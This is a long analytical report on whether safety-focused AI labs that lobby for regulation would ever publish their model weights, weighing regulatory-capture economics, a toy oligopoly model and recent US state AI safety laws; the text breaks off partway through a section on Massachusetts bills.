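# Would a safety-focused AI lab that seeks regulation release its models? Regulatory capture, mission and money in collapse or sale

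## The question and the terms it turns on

On 20 November 2023 Prakhar Gupta posted a petition on Change.org titled *Petition for OpenAI to Release their IP and Datasets*. Gupta thought that OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, might soon cease to exist, and asked "whoever is left in charge" to publish the weights of GPT-3, GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E before winding down the non-profit that controlled the company. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run and alter the model. Gupta also asked for the datasets behind those models, the techniques that had made them better than their peers, and the release of the company's patents, trademarks and other intellectual property under a Creative Commons licence.

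Three days earlier, OpenAI's board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Irish Times reported in *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) that by the end of the day Gupta wrote, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned.

Altman returned within days and the company carried on. The petition drew 49 signatures and no response from OpenAI, so it is not a measure of public demand. But it is a concrete example of a question that remains after the crisis. Some AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models), warn that their technology could do catastrophic harm, ask governments to regulate it, and keep their best models secret. Would such a company ever give its models away, even if it had no future of its own to protect? Critics suspect that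 it would not. They think the rules these companies ask for would shut out competitors, and that a company that wants this is unlikely to give competitors its technology.

### What a lab owns and what it could publish

An AI model calculates an output from an input, such as a question, and its weights are the numbers that determine the result. The developer sets them by running many examples through the model and adjusting the numbers until the outputs suit its purpose. The weights are then stored in a large file, which is easy to publish. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, lists code, training data and documentation alongside weights as things a developer can make available, each on its own terms. A lab could, for instance, give weights only to vetted researchers.

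Someone who has only the weights can still run and adapt the model, given enough computing power. The training code and data matter more for building the next model, but publishing the data raises legal problems. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on publicly available material and partly on data licensed from other companies. A licence to train on a text does not normally include the right to republish it, and much of the public material has owners too. Two months before the petition, the Authors Guild and several well-known novelists sued OpenAI over its use of their books (Fortune, 2023). The company later told the House of Lords that it could not build its models without copyrighted works (Artnet News, *Amid Multiple Lawsuits, OpenAI Says Creating A.I. Would Be ‘Impossible’*). Publishing the datasets during the lawsuit would have given the plaintiffs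 a list of the works OpenAI had used. A lab could therefore refuse Gupta's request for data for legal reasons unrelated to competition or catastrophic risk.

A lab can publish only part of its know-how. The GPT-4 report left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the amount of computing used in training, how the dataset was built and the training method, all of which OpenAI could have written down. The rest is in the heads of the staff, such as which experiments failed and what to do when a training run goes wrong. If those 747 people had gone to Microsoft, they would have taken that knowledge with them, whatever the board published.

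The petition asked for patents and trademarks to be released under a Creative Commons licence, which covers copyright but not patent or trademark rights. A patent is already a public document, so its owner gives it away by promising not to enforce it. A trademark no longer identifies its owner if everyone may use it. Contracts with customers, investors and suppliers of computing power can be worth a great deal to a buyer and almost nothing to the public, and their terms may forbid the lab to publish other things it holds.

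### Releasing weights and selling access

In this report, "releasing" a model means publishing its weights for anyone to download. Companies use the word more broadly, for any product launch. The usual alternative to publishing the weights is to sell access to the model. The developer keeps the weights on computers it controls, and customers send inputs and get outputs back through a web page or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. A model with public weights is an open-weight model, and one that outsiders can use only through the developer's computers is a closed model.

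OpenAI has both published a model's weights and sold access to a model. In 2019 it released GPT-2 in stages, starting with smaller versions, and published the full weights after it saw no significant misuse. In 2020 it sold access to the much more capable GPT-3 through an API. In its comment to the NTIA on open model weights, OpenAI (2024) repeated the reasons it had given at the time, which were that selling the technology would help pay for its research and that an API would let it adjust access if a model turned out to have harmful uses. Its original announcement of the OpenAI API listed the funding reason first.

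OpenAI has used this control. In the same comment, it described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run a copy on their own machines without going through OpenAI. Selling access also lets the developer charge for every use, so control over access comes up in both commercial and safety arguments.

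A developer that releases weights permanently loses this control. It can take down the file it posted, but everyone who has downloaded the file can pass it on. The NTIA's example is Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI published through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central point where anyone could stop the sharing. Users can also remove a model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples, and then distribute the altered version. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could retrain them for harm and that the company would be unable to add protections or revoke access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats the spread of risk from released weights as irreversible.

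Very large models mostly run in commercial data centres, and the NTIA points out that legal orders to take a model down are more likely to be effective there than against a model that fits on a laptop. Such orders can somewhat limit the use of a large model after its release, but they can't recall the weights.

A leader who is unsure about releasing a model's weights, for whatever reason, has grounds to wait, because a release is permanent and a company that keeps its weights this year can still publish them next year. A company about to close can't postpone the decision that way, which is why Gupta's timing was apt.

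### Capture, barriers and benefit corporations

*Regulatory capture* is the steering of regulation towards an industry's private benefit and away from the public interest. Some scholars use the term more loosely. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes, applies it to any process by which special interests affect what the state does. On that definition nearly all lobbying is capture, so the term is no longer much of a criticism. On the narrower definition, which *Brainrot* (2026) also adopts in a discussion of AI policy, a critic has to show both that a rule benefits the industry and that it works against the public interest, because a rule that profits the company that asked for it may still serve the public.

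Capture can occur without bribery or even bad faith. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this point about AI, and *Law Proofing the Future* describes one way it can happen. Legislators who know they don't understand a fast-moving technology seek advice from people who do, many of whom work for the dominant companies. Those companies' employees can be sincere and still favour rules that suit their employer.

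A *barrier to entry* is a cost that a new competitor must bear and that keeps some competitors out. OpenAI gave an example in its 2024 comment. It argued that testing for catastrophic risks adds at most a small fraction to the cost of a model that took hundreds of millions of dollars to build, but could take up a substantial part of the budget for a small training run. Requiring every developer to run the tests would therefore burden small developers far more than OpenAI, and the company concluded that governments should exempt the small ones. The example shows that a leading lab understood how safety rules can exclude rivals and, in this instance, asked for a rule that would exclude fewer of them.

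The third term, *public benefit corporation*, concerns what the leaders of these companies owe and to whom. Under the Delaware Code, it is a for-profit company whose managers must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. This duty is loose enough that directors could cite it whether they thought a release would help humanity or thought it reckless. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, states its public benefit as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI in 2023 instead had a non-profit board in charge of a subsidiary that sold ChatGPT.

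### The inference and its rival

The critics' reasoning runs as follows.

1. The leaders of safety-focused labs seek regulation.
2. Regulation raises barriers to entry.
3. Barriers to entry are worth most to a firm whose assets are secret.
4. So the leaders would not release their models, even if the company were failing.

There is plenty of evidence for the opening premise, that safety-focused AI labs seek regulation, though some of it is weak. In *Questions for the Record*, written answers to a US Senate committee, Altman (2023) looked forward to helping develop "a balanced approach" to AI legislation, which is a vague commitment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more specific. He said in a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website that all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing.

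The reasoning behind premise 3 is that a regulatory barrier stops newcomers from building an equally good model, but it takes secrecy to stop them from copying the existing one. If anyone can download a company's best model, rivals can offer it at little more than the cost of running it, so a rule that keeps them from training their own protects the company very little.

This reasoning is common. Axios, in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), observed that companies with closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open-weight ones. It also reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, thinks such scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture. Amodei replied to accusations of this kind in his statement. He conceded that banning American companies from using open-weight models would protect US AI firms from competition, but said "that has never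 been my goal".

The conclusion is already false if taken literally, because OpenAI has released GPT-2, the image-recognition model CLIP, the speech-recognition model Whisper and the two gpt-oss models. The claim is worth testing only for the models a company depends on for revenue, such as GPT-4 in Gupta's petition. It also makes two assumptions that the numbered steps leave out. The first is that the leaders are free to decide, though investors, creditors, a board or a contract may determine the final decision. The second is that secrecy keeps its value as the company fails. A barrier is of no use to a firm that has stopped trading, unless someone will buy what it has kept secret.

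A rival explanation is that the lab's leaders believe their models are dangerous. They would then withhold the models and ask for regulation even if they gave no thought to competitors. Amodei argues in his statement that open-weight models potentially carry a higher risk because it is very hard to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them. The Next Web notes that he has argued this consistently, which is some evidence of sincerity, but Anthropic has sold access to closed models for most of that time, so his belief and his business have rarely conflicted. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company also told prospective investors, who might prefer not to hear it, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is also some evidence of sincerity, though it is weakened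 by the legal motive that companies selling shares have to disclose every risk they can think of.

Others dispute the safety case for withholding weights. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, which the teaching and research group fast.ai published in July 2023, about four months before the petition, argues that anyone with the full version of a powerful model has far more power than people who can use it only through a restricted service. If so, withholding weights creates a danger by concentrating that power in a few hands. A leader could sincerely believe that withholding them is safer and still be wrong.

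Both explanations can be true of one company, and even of one decision. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons for not disclosing how it built GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge in March 2023 that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change. This is unusually direct testimony that commercial reasons came first, but only for one decision at one date. It doesn't show what the same people would have done with the weights if the company had been about to disappear.

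Each step needs different evidence. Premise 2 is a claim in economics, and the next section explains how a regulation can raise the profits of the firm that asks for it. The record of which rules the companies have requested, and whom those rules would bind, tests premise 1 and shows whether premise 2 holds for those rules. The 2026 dispute over open-weight models tests both premises again, with more money at stake. Premise 3 depends on when a release is profitable, and the cases where it would be could also show whether the commercial and safety motives differ. Whether leaders are free to decide, as the argument assumes, depends on boards, charters and contracts. OpenAI's crisis, and what happened to the models of labs that became insolvent or found a buyer, test the conclusion in the circumstances Gupta had in mind.

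## How a regulation can raise the profits of the firm that asks for it

A firm that asks for regulation is asking to spend money on running tests and keeping records, and perhaps to wait for permission to sell. The critics' second premise, that regulation raises barriers to entry, explains the request only if the firm gains more from having fewer or weaker competitors than it spends on complying. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when this happens, mostly in the oil, trucking and airline industries.

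### Why an industry might prefer a rule to cash

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually acquired by the industry it governs and is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state can coerce people, which no company can do, and Stigler listed four ways an industry can profit from that power. The state can subsidize the industry, keep out new rivals, fix prices, or hamper substitutes and promote complements. In his example of the last, butter producers want to suppress margarine and encourage bread.

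An industry may prefer regulation to a subsidy because newcomers would share the subsidy. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. He argued that existing refiners preferred the quota because they would have had to share the cash with every new refinery. Consumers tolerated the quota because each of them lost too little to bother learning about it and voting against it, while the refiners had a strong reason to pay attention.

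Stigler's best evidence came from state limits on the weight of trucks. Every American state had such limits by the early 1930s, and the railways, which were losing short-haul freight to trucks, stood to gain from strict ones. Stigler found looser limits in states where rail journeys were long (so that trucks competed less with trains), where farmers owned many trucks, and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The third factor reflects the public interest, since heavy trucks damage poor roads. So even in Stigler's data, the interests of both the public and the railways seem to have shaped the limits.

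Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. This difference is harder to explain by road damage, because a truck with the same load wears out the road equally in both cases. A rule that helps a competitor and does nothing for its stated purpose is much better evidence of private influence than the existence of a weight limit alone.

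Stigler argued that small firms get more out of the political process than their size would suggest, because they have votes and sympathetic legislators. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8%. His theory would therefore predict an exemption for small companies, and the industry may still have helped write a bill that includes one.

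### Airlines before 1978

From 1938, American airlines needed the Civil Aeronautics Board's approval for each interstate route and for their fares. Stigler noted that by 1971 the Board had not let in a single new trunk airline (a major long-distance carrier). The industry's traffic grew about 230-fold between 1939 and 1974.

Airlines that flew only within one state were outside the Board's control, so economists could compare their fares with those of regulated airlines. Theodore Keeler of Berkeley used the record of Pacific Southwest Airways, a Californian carrier, to estimate what less regulated airlines would have charged on 30 busy routes. The published fares for 1969 were 20% to 95% higher than his estimates. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, checked and extended this work. Its *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States*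 (1977) put average fares nationwide at 22% to 52% above the less regulated level, depending on the year, and the cost to passengers at $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year. William Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, thought that regulation had allowed fares as much as 50% to 100% higher. All of these figures are rough because they compare real fares with those of a market that did not exist, but in each case the regulated fares were higher.

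Most of the difference seems to have gone on the airlines' costs rather than profit. The airlines couldn't compete on price, so they competed on service, above all by flying more often, and they filled only 52% to 59% of their coach seats in the years GAO examined. The savings GAO estimated came mainly from putting more seats on each plane, filling more of them and keeping the planes in the air for longer. Its estimates still allowed the airlines an ordinary return on their capital. A barrier to entry can therefore raise prices a great deal without making the protected firms rich, if they still compete with each other in other ways.

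The Board's rules also had little to do with safety. A separate body, the Federal Aviation Administration, certified aircraft and pilots, and GAO cited studies that found economic regulation had hardly any effect on accidents. Congress could therefore keep the safety rules when it deregulated fares and routes in 1978. With a requirement to test AI models for dangerous abilities, it would be harder to remove the barrier to competitors and keep the safeguard, because the same test would serve as both.

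### Making competitors' business dearer

Stigler mostly treated an industry as a unit. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, looked instead at one leading firm surrounded by small competitors. Such a firm can gain by raising its competitors' costs, even if doing so costs it something too. Salop and Scheffman compared this with predatory pricing, where a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. The predator loses money immediately and can only hope to earn it back, whereas a firm that raises its rivals' costs can gain at once, because a competitor with higher costs sells less even if it never closes. They wrote that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the leader virtually nothing.

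They start from the leader's *residual demand*, the demand left over once the small firms have sold all they want to at the going price. If a rule raises the small firms' costs, they sell less, and the leader can charge more for the same quantity as before. The strategy is profitable if that price increase is larger than the increase in the leader's own average cost at its original output.

How far the price rises depends on the market. Write *s* for the leader's market share, *d* for the elasticity of demand (the percentage by which purchases fall when the price goes up by 1%) and *f* for the elasticity of the small firms' supply (the percentage by which their sales rise when the price does). A firm's marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. The set-up then gives, for a small change:

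price rise = rise in rivals' marginal cost × 1 / (1 + *d* / ((1 − *s*) × *f*))

In an invented example, a leader has 60% of the market, the demand elasticity is 0.5 and the supply elasticity is 2. A rule that adds a dollar to its rivals' marginal cost raises the price by about 62 cents, so the leader gains if the rule adds less than that to its own average cost. If buyers are more willing to go without, with a demand elasticity of 2, the price rises by only 29 cents. An AI company whose customers could easily switch to a foreign model that escaped the rule would be closer to the second case.

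A regulation can raise a firm's profits even if it raises rivals' costs by the same amount. Salop and Scheffman found that where barriers already keep new firms out, an equal rise in every firm's costs can increase the whole industry's profits, provided that marginal costs rise by more than average costs and buyers are not very sensitive to price. Price follows the cost of the last unit sold, so it can rise by more than the average cost per unit. Salop and Scheffman also allowed for strategies that increase demand, which may leave consumers better off despite a higher price. A safety standard might increase demand if it made customers trust the product.

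Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that this literature has concentrated on variable costs, which grow with the amount a firm sells. Testing an AI model before launch is mostly a fixed cost, since a developer needs much the same tests for a thousand customers as for a hundred million. A fixed cost does not itself give a firm that stays in business a reason to charge more, but it affects the price by changing how many firms stay.

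### A toy model with four firms

The numbers in this example are illustrative and are not estimates for the AI industry. Four identical firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to produce, and the price is 100 minus the total amount they sell. Each firm chooses the output that earns it the most, given what the others sell. With *n* firms, each sells 100/(*n*+1) units at a price of 100/(*n*+1) and earns (100/(*n*+1))². That comes to 400 each with four firms, 625 with three and 1,111 with two. The government then requires each firm to spend a fixed sum on safety tests, and firms leave the market one at a time until the rest can cover the cost.

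| Rule | Firms left | Price | Profit of each remaining firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 20 | 400 |
| Every firm must spend 500 | 3 | 25 | 625 − 500 = 125 |
| Every firm must spend 700 | 2 | 33 | 1,111 − 700 = 411 |
| Two firms must spend 500, two are exempt | 3 | 25 | 125 for the regulated firm, 625 for each exempt firm |

The 500 rule drives out the fourth firm but leaves the survivors worse off, because each gains 225 from that firm's exit and pays 500 under the rule. A critic who shows that a rule would eliminate a competitor therefore still has to show that the survivors would gain more than they pay.

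Under the 700 rule, two firms leave and the other two each earn 11 more than before. With two survivors, the rule raises their profits only if it costs between 625, below which a third firm stays, and 711, above which the tests cost more than the survivors gain from having fewer rivals. (A cost of more than 1,111 leaves one firm, which gains if the cost is below 2,100.) Because the firms are identical, the model doesn't determine which of them survive. A firm with an even chance of surviving could expect to earn about 206 under the 700 rule, compared with 400 under no rule. Only a firm that is fairly sure of surviving, perhaps because it has patient investors or a lot of cash, has a reason to ask for the rule.

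Once some rule is certain to come, a firm that is sure of surviving earns 125 under the 500 rule and 411 under the 700 rule, so it would lobby for the stricter one even if the additional tests made nobody safer. A company might therefore fight against any regulation, lose, and then argue for tougher requirements than its opponents wanted.

A safety-focused lab is most like a firm that already tests. Suppose one of the four firms spends 300 on tests because its leaders think it is right, and so earns 100 while its rivals earn 400. If the 300 counts towards the 500 that the government now demands, the rule costs this firm only 200 more, and if it survives, its profit rises from 100 to 125. The other two survivors' profits fall from 400 to 125. The firm that already tests therefore gains from a rule that makes everyone test, and it would ask for that rule whether it cared about safety or about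 profit. *Law Proofing the Future* describes a less innocent version, in which dominant technology companies promote standards that mirror their own practices, knowing that competitors with fewer resources or differently built systems will struggle to comply.

Exemptions can reverse the effect. In the last row of the table, two of the four firms are exempt from the 500 rule. One regulated firm leaves and the other's profit drops from 400 to 125, while each exempt firm's profit rises from 400 to 625. A company that asked for such a rule, and expected to be bound by it, would be raising its rivals' profits, although the firm that was already spending 300 would still go from 100 to 125. The toy model exaggerates this effect because all its firms are the same size. Exempting developers too small to win the leaders' customers costs the leaders very little, so an exemption in a real AI proposal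 is strong evidence of motive only if it covers serious rivals.

Unlike these firms, a developer that gives its models away earns nothing from the models themselves, so it loses money on them whether compliance costs 5 or 500. It will continue only if a patron pays, such as a parent company with another business, a government or a charity. Its exit would also help the remaining sellers more than the exit of a firm that charged for its product. If people could get an equally good product for free, the price in the toy model would be zero and all four firms would earn nothing, even before any rule. A modest testing requirement could therefore affect competition more by discouraging free models than by discouraging paid ones, though it might discourage neither if the patron is rich enough.

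### Sincere allies

So far the firms in these accounts have cared only about money. Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), added people who sincerely believe in the regulation they support. Yandle went to work for the US government in 1976, reviewing proposed regulations, and expected to teach the regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew it, and that the regulated industries did not always oppose costly rules. Some industry representatives were afraid that he would succeed in getting rid of the rules.

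Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" explanation takes its name from two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they close legal competitors for a day. The two groups need not like each other or even meet. Regulators also like the laws because a uniform closing time is easy to administer. According to Yandle, such arrangements succeed best when the "solution" to a real public concern also moves money to an organised group.

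In AI policy, the Baptists may work at a campaign group or at the company that profits from the rule. In either case, the company's profit does not show whether the rule makes anyone safer, just as the bootleggers' profit does not show whether Sunday closing reduces drunkenness.

The form of a rule may still reveal the bootleggers' interest. Closing the legal bars helps them, whereas sending more police after illegal liquor would ruin them and please the Baptists at least as much as closing the bars. Similarly, an observer can learn about an AI company's motives from whether it backs or opposes measures that serve safety but lose it business. Its support for measures that serve both safety and its business reveals almost nothing about those motives.

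Yandle's account fits so many cases that finding another shows little, since most laws have both high-minded supporters and someone who profits. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called it a "crude theory" and noted that scholars had used it to explain things as different as antitrust and the North American trade agreement. He had also pointed out in 1983 that protection can later hold a firm back. Telephone regulation gave AT&T a monopoly but barred it from newer fields, which microwave, satellite and computer technology then made more attractive than its protected market. An AI company that gets rules written around its present methods runs a similar risk, and would probably face it sooner.

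### What it takes to show capture

Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviews what economists had learned about how firms influence their regulators, focusing mainly on utilities. One approach in the review, in the spirit of Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, involves a legislature, an agency and a firm. The legislature wants to control the firm but doesn't know its true costs, so it sets up the agency to find out. The agency can report what it learns or keep quiet. The firm keeps more profit if the legislature doesn't know its costs, so it has a reason to reward the agency's silence, perhaps with a later job in the industry. The review also covers lobbying by supplying information and outright pressure on officials.

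In this model a captured agency goes easy on the firm, whereas in Stigler's account it keeps the firm's competitors out. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call the weakening of rules for the industry's benefit "corrosive capture" and think it has been the more common complaint in recent decades. An AI company can therefore engage in capture by lobbying against safety rules as well as by lobbying for them. People who use the word only for labs that ask to be regulated leave out what may be the larger part of capture.

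Carpenter and Moss say a critic who alleges regulatory capture must start from an account of the public interest that evidence could prove wrong. The critic must then show that the change benefited the industry and harmed the public, and that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused part of it. Showing that the industry gained is not enough because, as the economist Roger Noll put it, every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is "virtually certain to succeed".

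Their examples show how often the proof falls short. When large textile firms that had already met a limit on cotton dust stopped asking for it to be changed, the economist Kip Viscusi inferred that they valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. The toy model makes that plausible, but Carpenter and Moss reply that legislative inertia or public support could equally have kept the rule in place. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter's concluding chapter in the same book, cites new research on a supposedly classic case, US radio regulators' refusal in 1927 to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. Incumbent stations benefited, but listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision, and the researchers found essentially no evidence of improper influence. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board probably the nearest thing to a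 proven American case, but even there, no firm evidence shows that the airlines' own actions caused the policy. In 2006 Dal Bó called the evidence on the causes and consequences of capture "scarce", and Moss and Carpenter thought this still broadly true eight years later.

They admit that this standard, which requires proof of intent, will miss some real cases, because companies seldom write down that they want a safety rule in order to hurt competitors.

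### When a barrier is worth having

Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended Stigler's theory, accepts that a rule which favours large firms may do good on balance, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He notes that large drug companies can afford to prove a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small ones, and that the American banking rules of 2010 led many smaller banks to close. Neither observation alone justifies selling untested drugs or letting banks take any risk they like.

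Moss and Carpenter put the comparison into a formula. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its ordinary costs, and *C* the further loss that comes from special interests having bent it. If *B* − *K* − *C* is still positive, capture is "weak" and the public is better off with the bent rule than with none. If *C* is large enough to make the result negative, capture is "strong", and the government should replace the rule or drop it. (They allow for a threshold other than zero.)

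In the toy model, the 500 rule costs buyers about 388, because they buy less at a higher price, and it costs the firms 1,225 in profit, so *K* is about 1,613. Suppose two confident firms persuade the government to demand 700 instead, with no gain in safety. The total cost rises to about 1,756, so *C* is about 143. If the tests prevent harm worth 2,000, the 700 rule is wasteful but still worth having. If they prevent harm worth 1,700, the 500 rule is worth having but the 700 rule is not. The two firms gain the same amount by lobbying in either case, so a legislator can't tell from their gain which case applies and needs an estimate of *B*.

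For AI, *B* is the hard part to measure. Fares and crashes leave a statistical record, but nobody can count the catastrophes that a test has prevented, particularly if none has happened. Indirect evidence would support a testing rule if the tests regularly found dangerous abilities that the developer had missed, if developers then fixed the models or held them back, and if the requirement depended on what a model could do rather than who made it. It would count against the rule if models passed regardless of what the tests found, or if a much cheaper test caught the same problems.

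Stigler's treatment of the oil quotas suggests another check. Defenders of the quotas said they protected national defence, and Stigler answered that a tariff would have done so more economically, with the money going to the Treasury. The equivalent for AI might be for the government to pay for every firm's tests. In the toy model, all four firms would then stay and the price would remain at 20. But the public would pay 2,000 for four sets of tests, more than the 1,613 that the 500 rule costs everyone combined, so public payment is not obviously the better policy. Still, a lab that wanted only safety would have little reason to object to it, since it would save the lab money too. A lab that insisted on its competitors paying for their own tests would at least need to explain why.

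## Which rules AI companies have asked for, and whom they would bind

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee to consider a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Licensing is a well-known way to keep newcomers out of an industry, and critics soon accused OpenAI of wanting that. AI companies have since asked for many other rules, most of them milder. By the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed over how strict a safety law in Massachusetts should be, which is hard to explain if both simply want to make it as difficult as possible for competitors to enter the industry.

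### What researchers have found about capture in AI

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked AI policy experts what regulatory capture would look like. Most feared that companies would leave the country with weak rules or none. The critics' argument assumes the reverse, that the leading companies want more regulation than the public needs.

The team held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewees looked at a table of ways to influence policy, picked out the ones that mattered most in AI, and gave examples. Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13,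 influence over academic research in 10, and management of the information that reaches officials in 9. AI companies' status among policymakers and their influence on the media each came up in 7.

Most of the interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The researchers interviewed seventeen people, some of whom they found through acquaintances, so the study can't establish how often any of this happens. An expert at a European think tank described industry attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by raising the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced. AI companies often cite high thresholds as proof that they don't want to burden small competitors, but this expert saw them as a way to let models escape the law.

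*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites Yew and Judge as showing that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms. On this account, a company talks about safety to avoid binding rules, so the critics would be right to distrust the talk but would have mistaken its purpose.

Tran and colleagues tested a related theory, that companies gain control of regulators by supplying more technical material than anyone else. They collected public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, dropped mass-produced letters and very short submissions, and extracted the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. The public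 comments alone therefore give little support to the theory. But the study didn't measure whom the agencies listened to, and earlier work by Yackee and colleagues, which Tran and colleagues discuss, found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Companies that can get meetings with officials also have less need to put their best arguments in public comments.

### Three tests, and the licence Altman asked for

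A company that wants to exclude rivals and one that fears its own technology might support the same bill. Three questions help tell them apart, though none is decisive.

If a rule would bind its sponsor more than the sponsor's smaller rivals, that is evidence against the barrier theory, but only weak evidence if the exempt firms are too small to compete for the sponsor's customers. A company's support for a rule is better evidence of sincerity when the company loses money, customers or political friends by backing it than when it loses nothing. Support from experts with no stake in the company is no evidence of the company's motive, since Yandle's bootleggers also had sincere allies. Anyone who alleges capture has to deny that the rule serves the public, though, and the experts' support does bear on that question.

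The evidence on Altman's licensing proposal is mixed. OpenAI had just launched GPT-4, so a threshold based on capability would have bound it before almost anyone else, and Altman told the senators that he didn't want to slow down small start-ups. But he put no number on the threshold, and Congress never created the agency, so the request put no burden on OpenAI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has often criticised OpenAI, also called for a new agency at the same hearing. Still, a licensing agency can harm competition more than a published standard can, because it may refuse competent newcomers, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did for decades with new trunk airlines.

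### Disclosure in California, audits in Illinois

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, lets a developer launch a model without anyone's permission. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) lists the law's main requirements. The largest developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and the results of their risk assessments, report major incidents to the government, and protect whistleblowers. They are also legally accountable for keeping their own commitments.

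The law requires any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heavier duties, such as publishing the framework and the risk assessments. According to the California Assembly's analysis, legislators raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to "address opposition concerns". The higher threshold relieved medium-sized developers of the heavier duties, and removing the audits helped the largest developers too.

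Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, and OpenAI said after it passed that it could "live with it", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic's endorsement said the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed, much like the firm in the toy model that already ran tests. SB 53 therefore passes the first test, since its heavier duties bind Anthropic and not start-ups, but Anthropic's support is little evidence of its motive. The bill does better on independent support. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that the law was too weak because transparency alone does not make a developer fix anything.

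Illinois added the audits that California had dropped. Its SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. According to Tokmakov (2026), in *The State AI Law War*, the law has the same $500 million threshold and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed it, as did the Secure AI Project, a safety group that had supported the Californian law. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* took the two companies' endorsements as a sign that neither expected compliance to be onerous.

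A few months earlier, the two companies had disagreed in Illinois, where OpenAI supported SB 3444, a bill to shield frontier developers from liability for catastrophes, and Anthropic supported a rival bill, as Munis (2026) reported in Fortune. OpenAI also pressed New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, to align that state's AI safety bill with California's law instead of letting it go further, Tokmakov notes. In both cases OpenAI was trying to limit its own obligations. That fits the fears of Wei and colleagues' experts much better than the theory that leading labs want heavy regulation.

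These laws may affect small firms despite the exemptions. Tokmakov, a lawyer who advises businesses that build on the labs' models, expects large customers to start asking all their AI suppliers for published risk frameworks and independent verification. He sells compliance advice, so he has a reason to emphasise the burden. But if he is right, the exemptions protect start-ups less than the laws' sponsors say.

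### The rival texts in Massachusetts

The Massachusetts dispute began with two versions of one section in a long economic development bill. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3178* largely followed California and would have set up a commission to study outside audits and report by March 2027. *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment dated 23 July, replaced the study with two requirements, and the Senate passed a bill that included outside reviews.

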